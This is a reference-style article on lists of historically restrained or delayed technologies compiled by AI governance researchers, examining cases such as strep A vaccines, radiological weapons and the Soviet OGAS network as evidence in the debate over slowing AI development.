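# Lists of technological restraint compiled by AI governance researchers

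## Why researchers began listing technologies that were held back

Lists of technological restraint collect historical cases in which people could have built or used a valuable technology and did not. Since 2022, several researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how governments, companies and other institutions might steer artificial intelligence, have compiled such lists. The entries range from nuclear weapons programmes that states abandoned to climate experiments that universities cancelled. The compilers wanted to test the claim that someone will build AI whatever anyone else decides, because the gains are too large and the rivals too many. People who make this claim often treat it as an instance of a general rule about technology. Such a rule should have few exceptions in the historical record, so the compilers looked for them.

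### The claim that AI cannot be held back

One of the fullest statements of the claim is more recent than the lists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple, little more than the right combination of data and computing power, that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, he argues. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology has such economic and military value and nobody could enforce a deal. He adds that the money at stake, which he puts at trillions of dollars a year, makes even mild rules hard to pass at home.

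Amodei still allows for some slowing. He would deny autocracies the chips they need and have democracies use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully. So the dispute is partly about how much to slow down, who should do it and for how long. Some of his premises, such as the simplicity of the recipe for building AI, are specific to AI, and the history of other technologies will not settle them. But past cases can bear on two general ideas he also relies on, that a large enough reward overcomes any reluctance and that a rival will develop whatever one actor gives up.

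The point about rivals is familiar in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Suppose two states can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If only one races, it wins supremacy and the other is defeated. Each therefore races, though both might prefer that neither did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that most criticism of a moratorium concerns its feasibility and makes this argument, and they built a model to see when it holds. They set the value of winning safely at 1, gave racing a 15% risk of catastrophe, and let the harm from losing control of the system, which both states would suffer, rise above 1. When that harm is small and the two states are nearly level, both race. When it is large enough, both do better by pausing. For some values in between,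 the outcome depends on whether they trust each other; for others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, and one of them, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for one. Still, if the model is roughly right, rivalry alone does not make a race inevitable, because the outcome depends on how governments weigh danger against advantage. Judging that requires evidence of how governments and companies have handled tempting technologies in the past.

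By 2026 the debate was about actual proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition limiting the scale of AI training, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme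 to govern it (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

### Relinquishment, completion and a habit of dismissal

The call to hold back technologies is much older than the lists. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a Wired article, Bill Joy (2000) worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves, turning one accident into many. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered leaving the planet and building technical shields, but rejected both. He instead proposed "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, if necessary by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

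Joy had a precedent for relinquishing a technology. The United States had given up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. Its main rival, however, did not hold back. The research group AI Impacts, in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think is wrong. Joy foresaw this kind of problem. He noted that it gets harder to verify that others have relinquished a technology the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that the three technologies he was concerned about, unlike the nuclear technologies of 1945, did not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses.

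The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of the idea that technology will arrive regardless. His Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. On this view, the order of research matters little in the end, because a neglected capability will come within reach by some indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort suffices.

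Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, connects the conjecture to technological determinism, the view that technology develops and spreads largely regardless of what particular people choose. But the conjecture is much weaker than the claim that nobody can slow AI. It sets no deadline, so it would still hold if a capability arrived two centuries late. It also doesn't cover use, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet too hard to reach however long people tried, or it might be reachable only through a technology that people could develop but never do. A list of past cases cannot establish that people will never develop a technology, because someone may still do so later. Harrison finds it plausible that people will eventually build anything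 that gives a strong strategic advantage, and asks whether the long run means a year, a decade or 300 years.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) reported that people around her who worried about human extinction from AI were happy to advise against speeding AI up, but dismissed or ignored plans to actively slow it down. They argued that campaigning would mostly slow the United States or the most careful companies and give reckless developers the lead, that coordinating the whole world seemed hopeless, and that advocates would antagonise AI researchers whose goodwill they needed. Some thought faster progress was safer. Grace sensed that people assumed slowing a technology would be "a radical and unheard-of move". She also suspected that they treated a delay that could not last forever as no delay at all. And she thought their standards were uneven, since they had spent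 a decade and a half on the ambitious project of trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence.

Grace said she was describing her own circle. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, had noticed much the same thing four months earlier in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He wrote that proposals for containing advanced AI outright had received little attention, often because people expected less scrupulous developers to take over whatever a cautious one gave up. Historical cases are relevant to whether restraint is unheard of, but they have no bearing on whether faster progress is safer, and little on whether activists should risk falling out with AI researchers.

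### What a past case can show

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that an actor could have pursued. Technological delay occurs when a technology arrives or spreads later than it could have, even if nobody chose to delay it. For example, according to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Abandonment means ending work on a technology after development has begun. These categories overlap, since a government that cancels a half-built weapon because of its dangers has both abandoned it and shown restraint.

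At a minimum, a case can show that restraint is possible. One example is enough to refute the view that nobody ever forgoes a valuable technology, as long as the actor could have pursued it, had reason to want it, and decided against it. Even this can be hard to establish. Maas points out that when a state turns down a promising weapon, later observers tend to conclude that the weapon would never have worked and that the state knew this.

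To show that restraint is common, researchers need many sound cases of it, and also some count of the technologies that people could have restrained but did not. To show that restraint would work for AI, they also need to know what caused it in the past and whether the same causes operate now. A hundred cancelled weapons would be little help if governments cancelled them because they were expensive and had no customers.

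The question of frequency depends on some ideas from forecasting that are easier to see in an everyday example. A woman joins a gym in January and wonders whether she will still be going in June. She could judge from her timetable and her resolve, which is the inside view, or ask how often people like her kept going, which is the outside view. The people she compares herself with are her reference class, and the answer depends on whom she chooses. Other January joiners will probably give her a lower figure than people who have played sport all their lives. Hearing that nine January joiners lasted until June would not help her much unless she also knew the denominator, which is the total number who joined. Nine out of twelve would be far more encouraging than nine out of three hundred.

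A list of technological restraint includes only cases in which a technology was held back. Calculating how often restraint happens also requires the number of technologies that somebody could have restrained, and there is no register of those. The count of cases may be too high, because some may turn out not to be restraint. It may also be too low, because technologies that nobody built tend to survive only as obscure footnotes, as Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay, so a survey of documented cases probably misses many. It is also open to dispute which technologies AI should be compared with, and Harrison argues in much of the study that other writers have put AI in the wrong group.

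### The four collections

Researchers published four collections between August 2022 and October 2023.

- 9 August 2022: Maas introduced a survey of delay, restraint and abandonment, meant to find out what had caused them. Maas later put the working list at about 160 candidate cases, meaning entries that he had listed before checking that they belonged.
- 22 December 2022: Grace listed ten kinds of technology and research, and left room for more, to show that slowing valuable work for reasons of safety or ethics is commonplace.
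- 23 October 2023, at its last revision: AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained three cases that the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated, eleven plausible ones that nobody there had, and three set apart. It belongs to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, whose purpose is to learn when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive.
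- 27 October 2023: Harrison compared six cases (seven, by a count later in the same text) to find out whether protest had helped to restrain technologies comparable to AI.

These searches were connected. Harrison thanks Maas for comments, and Grace's essay appeared on the AI Impacts site. Fracking, recreational drugs and the genetic engineering of humans appear both on Grace's list and among AI Impacts' uninvestigated cases, so adding up the entries would count some technologies twice.

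## Katja Grace's 2022 list of valuable technologies slowed for safety or ethics

Grace's list fills about a page of her long essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She tentatively guessed that people should slow AI down, but mainly she wanted them to stop dismissing the idea before they had thought about it. Some dismissed it on the grounds that economic forces make any valuable technology unavoidable, and the list was her answer. She had already remarked that the world "barely pursues any technologies", but most unbuilt technologies are worthless, and not building them takes no restraint. The list therefore had to consist of technologies that people had good reason to want.

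### The test and the entries

Grace's list is meant to cover technologies with substantial economic value whose research or uptake is drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. A machine that takes fifty years to build does not qualify if engineers are building it as fast as they can, and neither does a drug that a company drops for lack of customers. Grace did not measure any of these criteria, and she wrote that she would "guess" at the value and that progress "appears" slow.

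Grace gives no detail for four of her ten entries: nuclear energy, fracking, recreational drug development and geoengineering. Under medical research, she cites a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, and the people who died of covid while vaccines went through the usual trials. Under genetics, she lists genetically modified food, gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows) and early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists doing that early work organised their own moratorium, and later followed guidelines that ruled out certain experiments.

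Grace gives more weight to the cloning and genetic modification of humans. As far as she knows, countries barely pursue either, even though they have made no explicit agreement to abstain and she thinks genetic modification would make them more competitive. Someone in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison.

Grace is unsure about the rest. She lists nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons, then adds "or maybe these just aren't useful", in which case they would fail her test. She opens the entry on scientific research about humans with a question, "Much of science about humans?" Her evidence is mostly a survey she ran, in which ethics review and European data rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the work, though she says she may have misunderstood the rules. In the last entry, she guesses that there are examples in fields that respectable scientists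 avoid. She says outsiders cannot easily tell a hopeless field from one that people wrongly shun. She is more confident that stigma slows research into intelligence, but can't say how valuable that research would be.

Grace drew partly on Maas's spreadsheet and essay and partly on suggestions from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. She thought many more things could go on the list but had no time to review them, so most of the entries are candidate cases. She concluded from them that intentionally slowing technologies, even when the caution is probably excessive, is "commonplace".

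A list without a denominator cannot support that claim about frequency. Someone looking for examples to win an argument will also notice the technologies people held back and overlook the ones they didn't. The list could still refute the view that slowing a valuable technology is unheard of, if somebody checks at least one entry and finds it sound. AI Impacts later investigated nuclear power and geoengineering. Its collection does not include Strep A vaccines, although they are Grace's most specific example, with a named agency, rough dates and a death toll.

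### Strep A vaccines

Strep A is a bacterium that usually causes sore throats and skin infections. In some people, the immune response to it also attacks the body, causing rheumatic fever and lasting heart damage. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines* (Vekemans, Gouvea-Reis and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure as Grace, 500,000 deaths a year, and attributes 319,000 of them to rheumatic heart disease. A vaccine could prevent many of these deaths, but if it contained bacterial proteins that resemble heart tissue, it might also trigger rheumatic fever.

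*Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) describes a small trial that gave some grounds for this fear. Between 1965 and 1967, researchers in Boston gave weekly injections of a partly purified strep protein to 21 healthy children whose brothers or sisters had had rheumatic fever. Two of the children developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The trial had no control group, so the researchers compared these 3 cases in 18 strep throats with 5 cases in 447 among unvaccinated siblings of earlier patients. One of the sick children had also caught a strain linked to rheumatic fever, so the vaccine may not have been the cause.

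Later results were much better. In the 1970s, researchers vaccinated volunteers with purified protein and then exposed them to the bacterium. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports that the vaccines were up to 89% effective, with no serious adverse events.

In January 1979, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, issued a rule against strep A organisms and their derivatives in vaccines. Grace describes this as a ban on human trials. A medical paper, *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, likewise refers to a ban on vaccine research in people that lasted two and a half decades.

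The FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) gives a different account, in which the rule came out of a review of old products already on the market. Many were mixtures of killed bacteria sold for colds, asthma or arthritis, with no standard for their contents. An expert panel judged the strep A in such mixtures an unacceptable risk, but it said it was not condemning purified strep proteins and noted that careful studies of them were under way. The FDA concluded that the rule had never applied to well-characterised vaccines in development. Because developers believed that it did, the agency removed it with effect from June 2006.

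A later trial supports the agency's account, which deserves some suspicion because the agency was explaining away its own rule. *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Recombinant Multivalent Group A Streptococcal Vaccine* reports that researchers began recruiting volunteers in Baltimore in October 1999. That was more than six years before the rule was removed. Asturias and colleagues list the FDA as the regulator for that trial, so the rule did not make human trials impossible.

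Karen Kotloff, who led the Baltimore trial, said in Reuters Health's *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial* (2004) that about 30 years had passed since a strep vaccine last entered a clinical trial. If her estimate is right, new trials had stopped before the rule existed. She credited the restart to laboratory work that had separated the parts of the protein thought to give protection from those thought to make the body attack its own tissue.

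Strep A vaccines pass Grace's test on value, which doesn't take into account who would have gained. SAVAC's *Group A Streptococcus* (2025), a report by a consortium that promotes these vaccines, estimates that vaccinating 30 years' worth of children would be worth between $1.7 trillion and $5.1 trillion, depending partly on the age at vaccination. The consortium puts a large drug company's expected profit, after allowing for the risk of failure, at about $2.5 billion. Value capture, the share of a technology's total benefit that the actor deciding on it would receive, was therefore tiny. Companies had little financial incentive to develop the vaccines, and they doubted that there was a market at all.

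Strep A vaccines probably also meet the criterion of having been slowed, though it is hard to say how much time the world lost. Researchers had promising results in the 1970s, then tested hardly any vaccines in people for two decades. In June 2026, 20 years after the rule was removed, there was still no strep A vaccine in phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval, as Morrison (2026) points out in *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine*. Walkinshaw and colleagues attribute some of the slow progress to lingering effects of the rule. Vekemans and colleagues name other obstacles, namely the diversity of strains, the lack of good animal models and the uncertain market.

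The cause was largely concern about safety, as the test requires. Both the rule and the researchers' own caution came from fear of giving people rheumatic fever.

So the case passes, but it does not fully support Grace's conclusion, which was about technologies that people slow intentionally. The FDA seems not to have intended to hold these vaccines back, so although they were clearly delayed, it is doubtful that the delay counts as restraint. The disease kills 500,000 people a year, but a vaccine would have prevented only some of those deaths, so the delay caused fewer than that. The most advanced candidate in 2023 matched, in theory, 75% of strains in North America but only 28% in East Africa, according to Walkinshaw and colleagues, though its developers expect it to protect more widely.

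The strep A case is better evidence for another argument in the same essay, where Grace responds to the worry that regulators understand too little about AI to regulate it well. She argues that regulators don't need to understand a broad field to slow it, and that ignorant rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. Morrison, who campaigns for faster vaccine trials, gives a similar account of the strep A rule, saying that researchers and funders could not tell what the regulator would allow, so they treated a narrow rule as a blanket moratorium.

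### Penicillin and the strength of economic forces

Grace also argues that valuable technologies often stall even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People had seen moulds and plants inhibit infection many times over the preceding millennia, but had done so little with the knowledge that Fleming's observation still counted as a discovery. Grace reasons that if relatively minor obstacles could delay something so valuable, the economic forces behind technology must be weaker than people think.

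Some of the obstacles were substantial. Fleming tried and failed to purify penicillin, which was unstable, as Gaynes (2017) explains in *The Discovery of Penicillin*. He then sent the mould to anyone who asked, hoping they would succeed. By the early 1930s, interest in antibacterial drugs had faded because for 20 years the only effective ones had been a syphilis treatment and its derivative. Interest revived after sulfa drugs proved effective in the mid-1930s. Ernst Chain, a scientist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper, and his supervisor Howard Florey assembled a team that purified penicillin and cured infected mice with it. By September 1943 there was enough for the Allied armed forces.

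The history of penicillin partly supports Grace. A small team solved the problem fairly quickly once it tried, so someone might have solved it years earlier. Pessimism seems to have held people back as much as the difficulty of the chemistry did. People are unlikely to pursue a reward they don't believe in, so penicillin is weaker evidence about technologies that investors already expect to be hugely profitable. The delay also wasn't an act of restraint, since nobody decided that the world should go without penicillin.

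### Coordination without treaties

Grace argues that large numbers of people often end up doing the same thing without any agreement. She is responding to people who think AI cannot be slowed, many of whom imagine that slowing it would take a global treaty that every party would be constantly tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because people know it is bad for them, and nobody enforces this. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them prettier than modern ones, because it is not done. In other cases people punish those who break a norm, and may also punish those who don't join in the punishing, so a norm can survive even when few people believe in the reasons for it.

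How far this applies to AI depends on how dangerous people think AI is, which Grace illustrates with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, and a player who builds loses 1. If only one builds, that player takes 10 from the other. Each player therefore does best by building, whatever the other does, as in the usual picture of an arms race. In a second version, if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. The average results are as follows.

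| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best to copy the other. If both expect restraint, neither gains by breaking it, so good reason to trust each other matters more than penalties for cheating. If catastrophe is certain, nobody should build at all, and AI becomes like sand. If catastrophe is very unlikely, the arms race returns. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and she concludes from the game only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

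The argument's weak point is that the players have to agree about the danger. A company that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% will see an arms race where its critics see nothing worth racing for, and better information will help only if it settles the disagreement. Grace's everyday examples are also easy to comply with, so her historical ones are more relevant. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others kept nuclear research from helping Germany by arranging for journals to register papers but delay publishing them. Grace also has the impression that countries with quite different cultures became cautious in similar ways about many technologies on her list. If that is right, national decisions can add up to something like an international policy. But she offers no country-by-country evidence, and nuclear weapons are restricted by a treaty, not only by separate national decisions.

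### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, responded to Grace's essay the day after it came out, in a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post that linked to it. He agreed with many of the essay's specific points but thought its title did not fit the content. Grace had suggested actions that included cutting investment in computing power, moving researchers from capabilities to safety, agreeing on precautions and warning the public. Brundage thought these were very different things, that many were already happening, and that only some amounted to slowing AI down. He would define slowing AI down as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He read many of Grace's arguments as a defense of AI policy in general.

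Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, asked whether holding back deployment would also slow capabilities by reducing revenue. Brundage answered that progress had depended only loosely on deploying the most powerful systems. Computing power had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, such as the video game market, and some owners regarded their laboratories as long-term investments. He added several times that this might change. He also thought companies could still deploy their systems, but much more carefully.

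Grace had said at the start that she was using the phrase broadly, to cover lower overall speed, a shift from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until they were safe. But Brundage's complaint is also relevant to her list of technologies, although he did not direct it there. Her test accepts either slow research or slow uptake, which are different. A fracking ban keeps a working technology out of use, while the recombinant DNA moratorium held up the research itself. The moratorium is the more relevant precedent for anyone who wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities in Brundage's sense.

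### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be, and that the United States strictly regulates new drugs, housing, nuclear power and dozens of other industries. They do not admire most of this regulation, and believe the FDA kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones. But they argue that it would be absurd to hold back medicine, housing and energy and not a technology that would kill everyone.

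They count any heavily regulated activity as an example, including hairdressing, for which every US state requires a licensing exam. This is a much looser test than Grace's. The exam shows that governments are willing to regulate, but it is weak evidence that they have held hairdressing back.

Grace returned to her list in 2026, in a post replying to people who say that nobody can prevent progress. She repeated the first nine entries but began with a more general example, asking whether such people really believe that the FDA does not slow the pharmaceutical industry. She suggested that they may be so used to the industry's pace that they no longer see it as slow. Or they may not count this as slowing progress because regulators aim at safety and the slowness is a side effect, in which case the same arrangement would be enough for AI. Some readers replied that AI is different.

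The new example is stronger than most of the old ones because drug regulators routinely and deliberately require companies to test valuable products before selling them. But it only shows slowing, whereas Grace now described the listed technologies as having slowed almost to a halt. That claim is bolder than the one she made in 2022, and it does not fit nuclear energy or genetically modified food, which many countries use. The strep A entry reappeared unchanged, as a ban on human trials.

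## Matthijs Maas's long list of "paths untaken"

The spreadsheet that Grace drew on was about sixteen times as long as her list. Matthijs Maas compiled it while working with a research group at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Unlike Grace, he did not limit his list to cases involving a concern about safety or ethics, so he could include a weapon that a government cancelled to save money.

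### The table and its scores

In a series of forum comments, Maas described the table as a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases. It includes cases where one actor chose restraint alone, several actors coordinated it, or outsiders imposed it, as Israel tried to do when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Maas also assessed how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

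A case can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that no state has ever built, which is a very strong example of restraint. But it is a poor guide to a technology that companies sell to millions of customers, because only a government would want such a bomb.

Maas called his assessments subjective and said that many of the cases needed much more investigation. His comments and essay do not give the individual scores or explain how he arrived at them, so it is hard to know whether another researcher would have scored the cases the same way.

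He expected to turn the work into a paper or post within about a month. His Verfassungsblog essay came out in August 2022, but he presented it as work in progress. In June 2023 he discussed the research on a podcast, *Can we pause AI Development?*, and the episode notes still described the table as an "incomplete longlist database". That November he gave the subject a single entry in LawAI's long literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*. There he attributes delay and restraint to regulation, public opposition and historical accident. Besides weapons, his examples are nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops, which are all on Grace's list too.

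The full paper does not seem to have appeared. It is not among Maas's forum posts, and the recent publications on his LawAI profile are about other subjects, such as international institutions for AI and AI systems that follow treaties. The essay therefore remains the main published account of the survey. It names about twenty examples, in two groups.

### Technologies that arrived late

One group consists of technologies that people could have had decades or even centuries earlier. Maas gives six apparent causes.

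| Cause of the delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle in weaving |
| Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local tastes | Early electric cars in the United States |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year firearms ban in Japan |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles |
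| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks |

The last example concerns AI itself. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, learn from data. Much early AI research was instead "symbolic", meaning that programmers wrote rules for the machine to follow. Maas suggests that symbolic AI attracted the early attention and funding, which may have held neural networks back by decades.

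Maas borrows the researcher Sarah Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery". Once engineers have built specialised hardware for one kind of research, other kinds become more expensive to pursue, particularly for academics, so a good approach can fall behind. He acknowledges that the effect on neural networks was not permanent.

Of these examples, only the firearms ban clearly involves someone deciding that a society should go without a technology. People avoided sawmills partly because they thought a rule was stricter than it was, as developers did with strep A vaccines.

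If Maas is right about the causes, the delays are still evidence against a strong form of technological determinism. They would mean that usefulness does not determine when a technology arrives, and that a mistaken belief about the law can matter more than potential profits.

### Technologies that people dropped or never built

Maas's other group is closer to restraint. It consists of technologies that people had thought of, and often begun to develop, before giving them up. Most are military. He writes that concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. Treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

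He also includes a few civilian and scientific projects. France abandoned its hovertrains, which ride on a cushion of air, because of conflicts of interest among the state's elite. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year initiative to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. The list also has nuclear-powered aircraft and Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications.

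Maas gives no cause for some entries. Teller's bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and Maas reports only that it never got past planning. That would be restraint if generals were frightened of the bomb, but they may simply not have wanted it because they had no target that called for one of that size.

Another entry, biological weapons programmes that were slow or not very effective, looks doubtful because trying and failing to build a weapon isn't restraint. In his later literature review for LawAI, Maas attributes the poor results of five programmes, run by the US, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, to practical problems. They struggled partly because making such weapons takes skills and organisation that people can't learn from scientific papers.

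A total of 160 also means little unless the reader knows how Maas counted cases. He could reasonably have counted each abandoned nuclear weapons programme separately, in which case these programmes alone would make up a tenth or more of the table, or grouped them all in a single row.

### Radiological weapons

Maas writes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, popularly called "death dust", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The case is a good test of his list because historians have since studied all three programmes.

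The weapons once looked promising. In May 1941, an American scientific committee listed three possible military uses of nuclear fission, in this order: radioactive material dropped from aircraft, engines for submarines, and "violently explosive bombs", according to Bidgood, Meyer and Potter's *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*. The United States and the Soviet Union later tested radiological weapons extensively, but both had stopped by the late 1950s. No country seems to have added them to its arsenal.

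The American programme had enthusiastic scientists behind it. *Death Dust*, a comparison of five countries' programmes by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, reports that these scientists won over the military's technical staff but not the rest of the government, and that the weapons lost out on funding to chemical and nuclear ones. In International Security's podcast *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), Sarah Bidgood explains that the designers settled on a radioactive form of the metal tantalum, which only one reactor in the country could make. The government gave priority to producing plutonium for atomic bombs. The test weapons also spread their contents poorly. The programme ended in about 1954.

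Soviet scientists suggested using fission products as a poison in 1941, but their superiors turned them down. According to Bidgood, a new class of weapon had little chance in the Soviet system without a very senior supporter. Serious work began only in the late 1940s, after spies reported that the Americans were working on such weapons. The programme faded by about 1958. By then the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, the programme's senior backers had died or moved on, and the Americans had stopped. The tests had also harmed the people who carried them out, though Potter and colleagues think health and safety mattered less than the other causes.

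Britain provides the best evidence of moral reluctance. King (2022), in *A weapon too far*, follows British research from 1940 to 1955 and gives several reasons why it ended, including technical difficulties, cost and competition from other weapons. He also names public and political aversion and resistance from some of the scientists. But in 1943, officials in the British atomic programme saw a moral advantage in radioactive dust over other weapons. It could take a week or two to deliver a fatal dose, so an attack could empty an industrial city without killing many people, as long as residents detected the radiation quickly and left. King points out that the officials gave little thought to the long-term effects of radiation.

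American supporters similarly argued that an army could warn people to leave an area before contaminating it. Their opponents called the weapons insidious and compared them to poison gas. Bidgood found this debate much less developed than the one about nuclear weapons, probably because no government got as far as deciding how it would use radiological ones.

Maas is right that three states abandoned a weapon they had once taken seriously, but the histories give only limited support to the idea that they did so out of restraint. The weapons were hard to make, did not work very well and seemed unnecessary to governments that had hydrogen bombs. Giving up a weapon because you have acquired a far more destructive one is not a very encouraging example of restraint. Still, Bidgood and colleagues think the outcome was not inevitable, and they stress the influence of individual advocates, bureaucratic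 politics and bad intelligence.

The United States stopped its programme, and the Soviet Union stopped a few years later without a treaty or inspections. The Americans seem not to have known that the Soviet programme existed. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter told Kaplan, in an interview also titled *Death Dust*, that poor intelligence had reduced the perceived need to invest more in the American one. Had the Americans known, they might have kept going. The episode suggests that rivals respond to what they believe about each other, and that ignorance can sometimes prevent a race. Governments could not count on such ignorance with AI, since companies advertise their progress.

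The attempt at a treaty came much later and had nothing to do with the decision to stop. According to a timeline by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in *"Dirty Bomb" Threat Awakens Dormant Disarmament Conference*, the UN General Assembly asked its disarmament negotiators to consider radiological warfare in 1969, but they saw no practical need to discuss measures against it. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban. Other countries disputed its scope and definitions, and many thought the ban unimportant, partly because the old programmes were still secret. Negotiators also argued over whether it should cover attacks on nuclear facilities, which became a more pressing question after Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor.

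Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke, who studied the negotiations from 1979 to 1992, conclude that the talks were in many ways a means to other goals rather than a priority. States evidently do not need a treaty to give up a weapon they no longer want. But without a treaty, other countries remained free to pursue radiological weapons, and Iraq tested them several times before the 1991 Gulf War.

### OGAS, the Soviet computer network

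OGAS was a Soviet plan for a national computer network to help run the planned economy. Maas calls it an early "internet" and writes that a Soviet committee "pulled the plug" on it. He gives no reason for the decision, but the usual explanation is that Soviet institutions were fighting over who would control the network and its information.

On that explanation, OGAS failed for a different reason than radiological weapons, which officials dropped mainly because they no longer seemed worth having. The network could have benefited the Soviet Union as a whole and still threatened the ministries whose cooperation it needed. Value capture fits this case because the benefits would have been spread across the economy, while the officials who would have lost power could block the plan.

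The case shows that a state can fail to build something useful to it, even during an intense rivalry with another superpower. That counts against the assumption that governments reliably pursue whatever gives them an advantage. But OGAS also fits the pessimists' argument, because the Soviet Union went without its network while the United States built one anyway, and the world got the internet. OGAS is a useful case for studying whether infighting can keep a technology out of one country, but it gives no reason to think that infighting could keep a technology out of the world.

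### Why Maas thinks mundane motives matter

Maas sorts the reasons for dropping a technology into rough groups. Sometimes people thought, rightly or wrongly, that the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases the main cause was political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases".

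He gives no figures for any of these groups, but "a few" suggests that most of the 160 candidates are not examples of people giving up a technology because it was dangerous. If so, the list offers limited support for the hope that fear of AI will be enough to slow it down.

Maas nevertheless thinks the other cases matter to policy. They suggest that whether a feasible technology arrives also depends on what decision-makers believe, which institutions stand to gain and where earlier investment has gone. If science were the only obstacle, lawyers and officials would have little influence over which technologies arrive. People might influence all three of these factors, and Maas suggests changing how policymakers think about AI, altering the interests of the institutions involved, and redirecting investment in hardware. Redirecting investment would be a deliberate version of the hardware lottery,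 in which money goes into hardware suited to some approaches so that others become harder to pursue.

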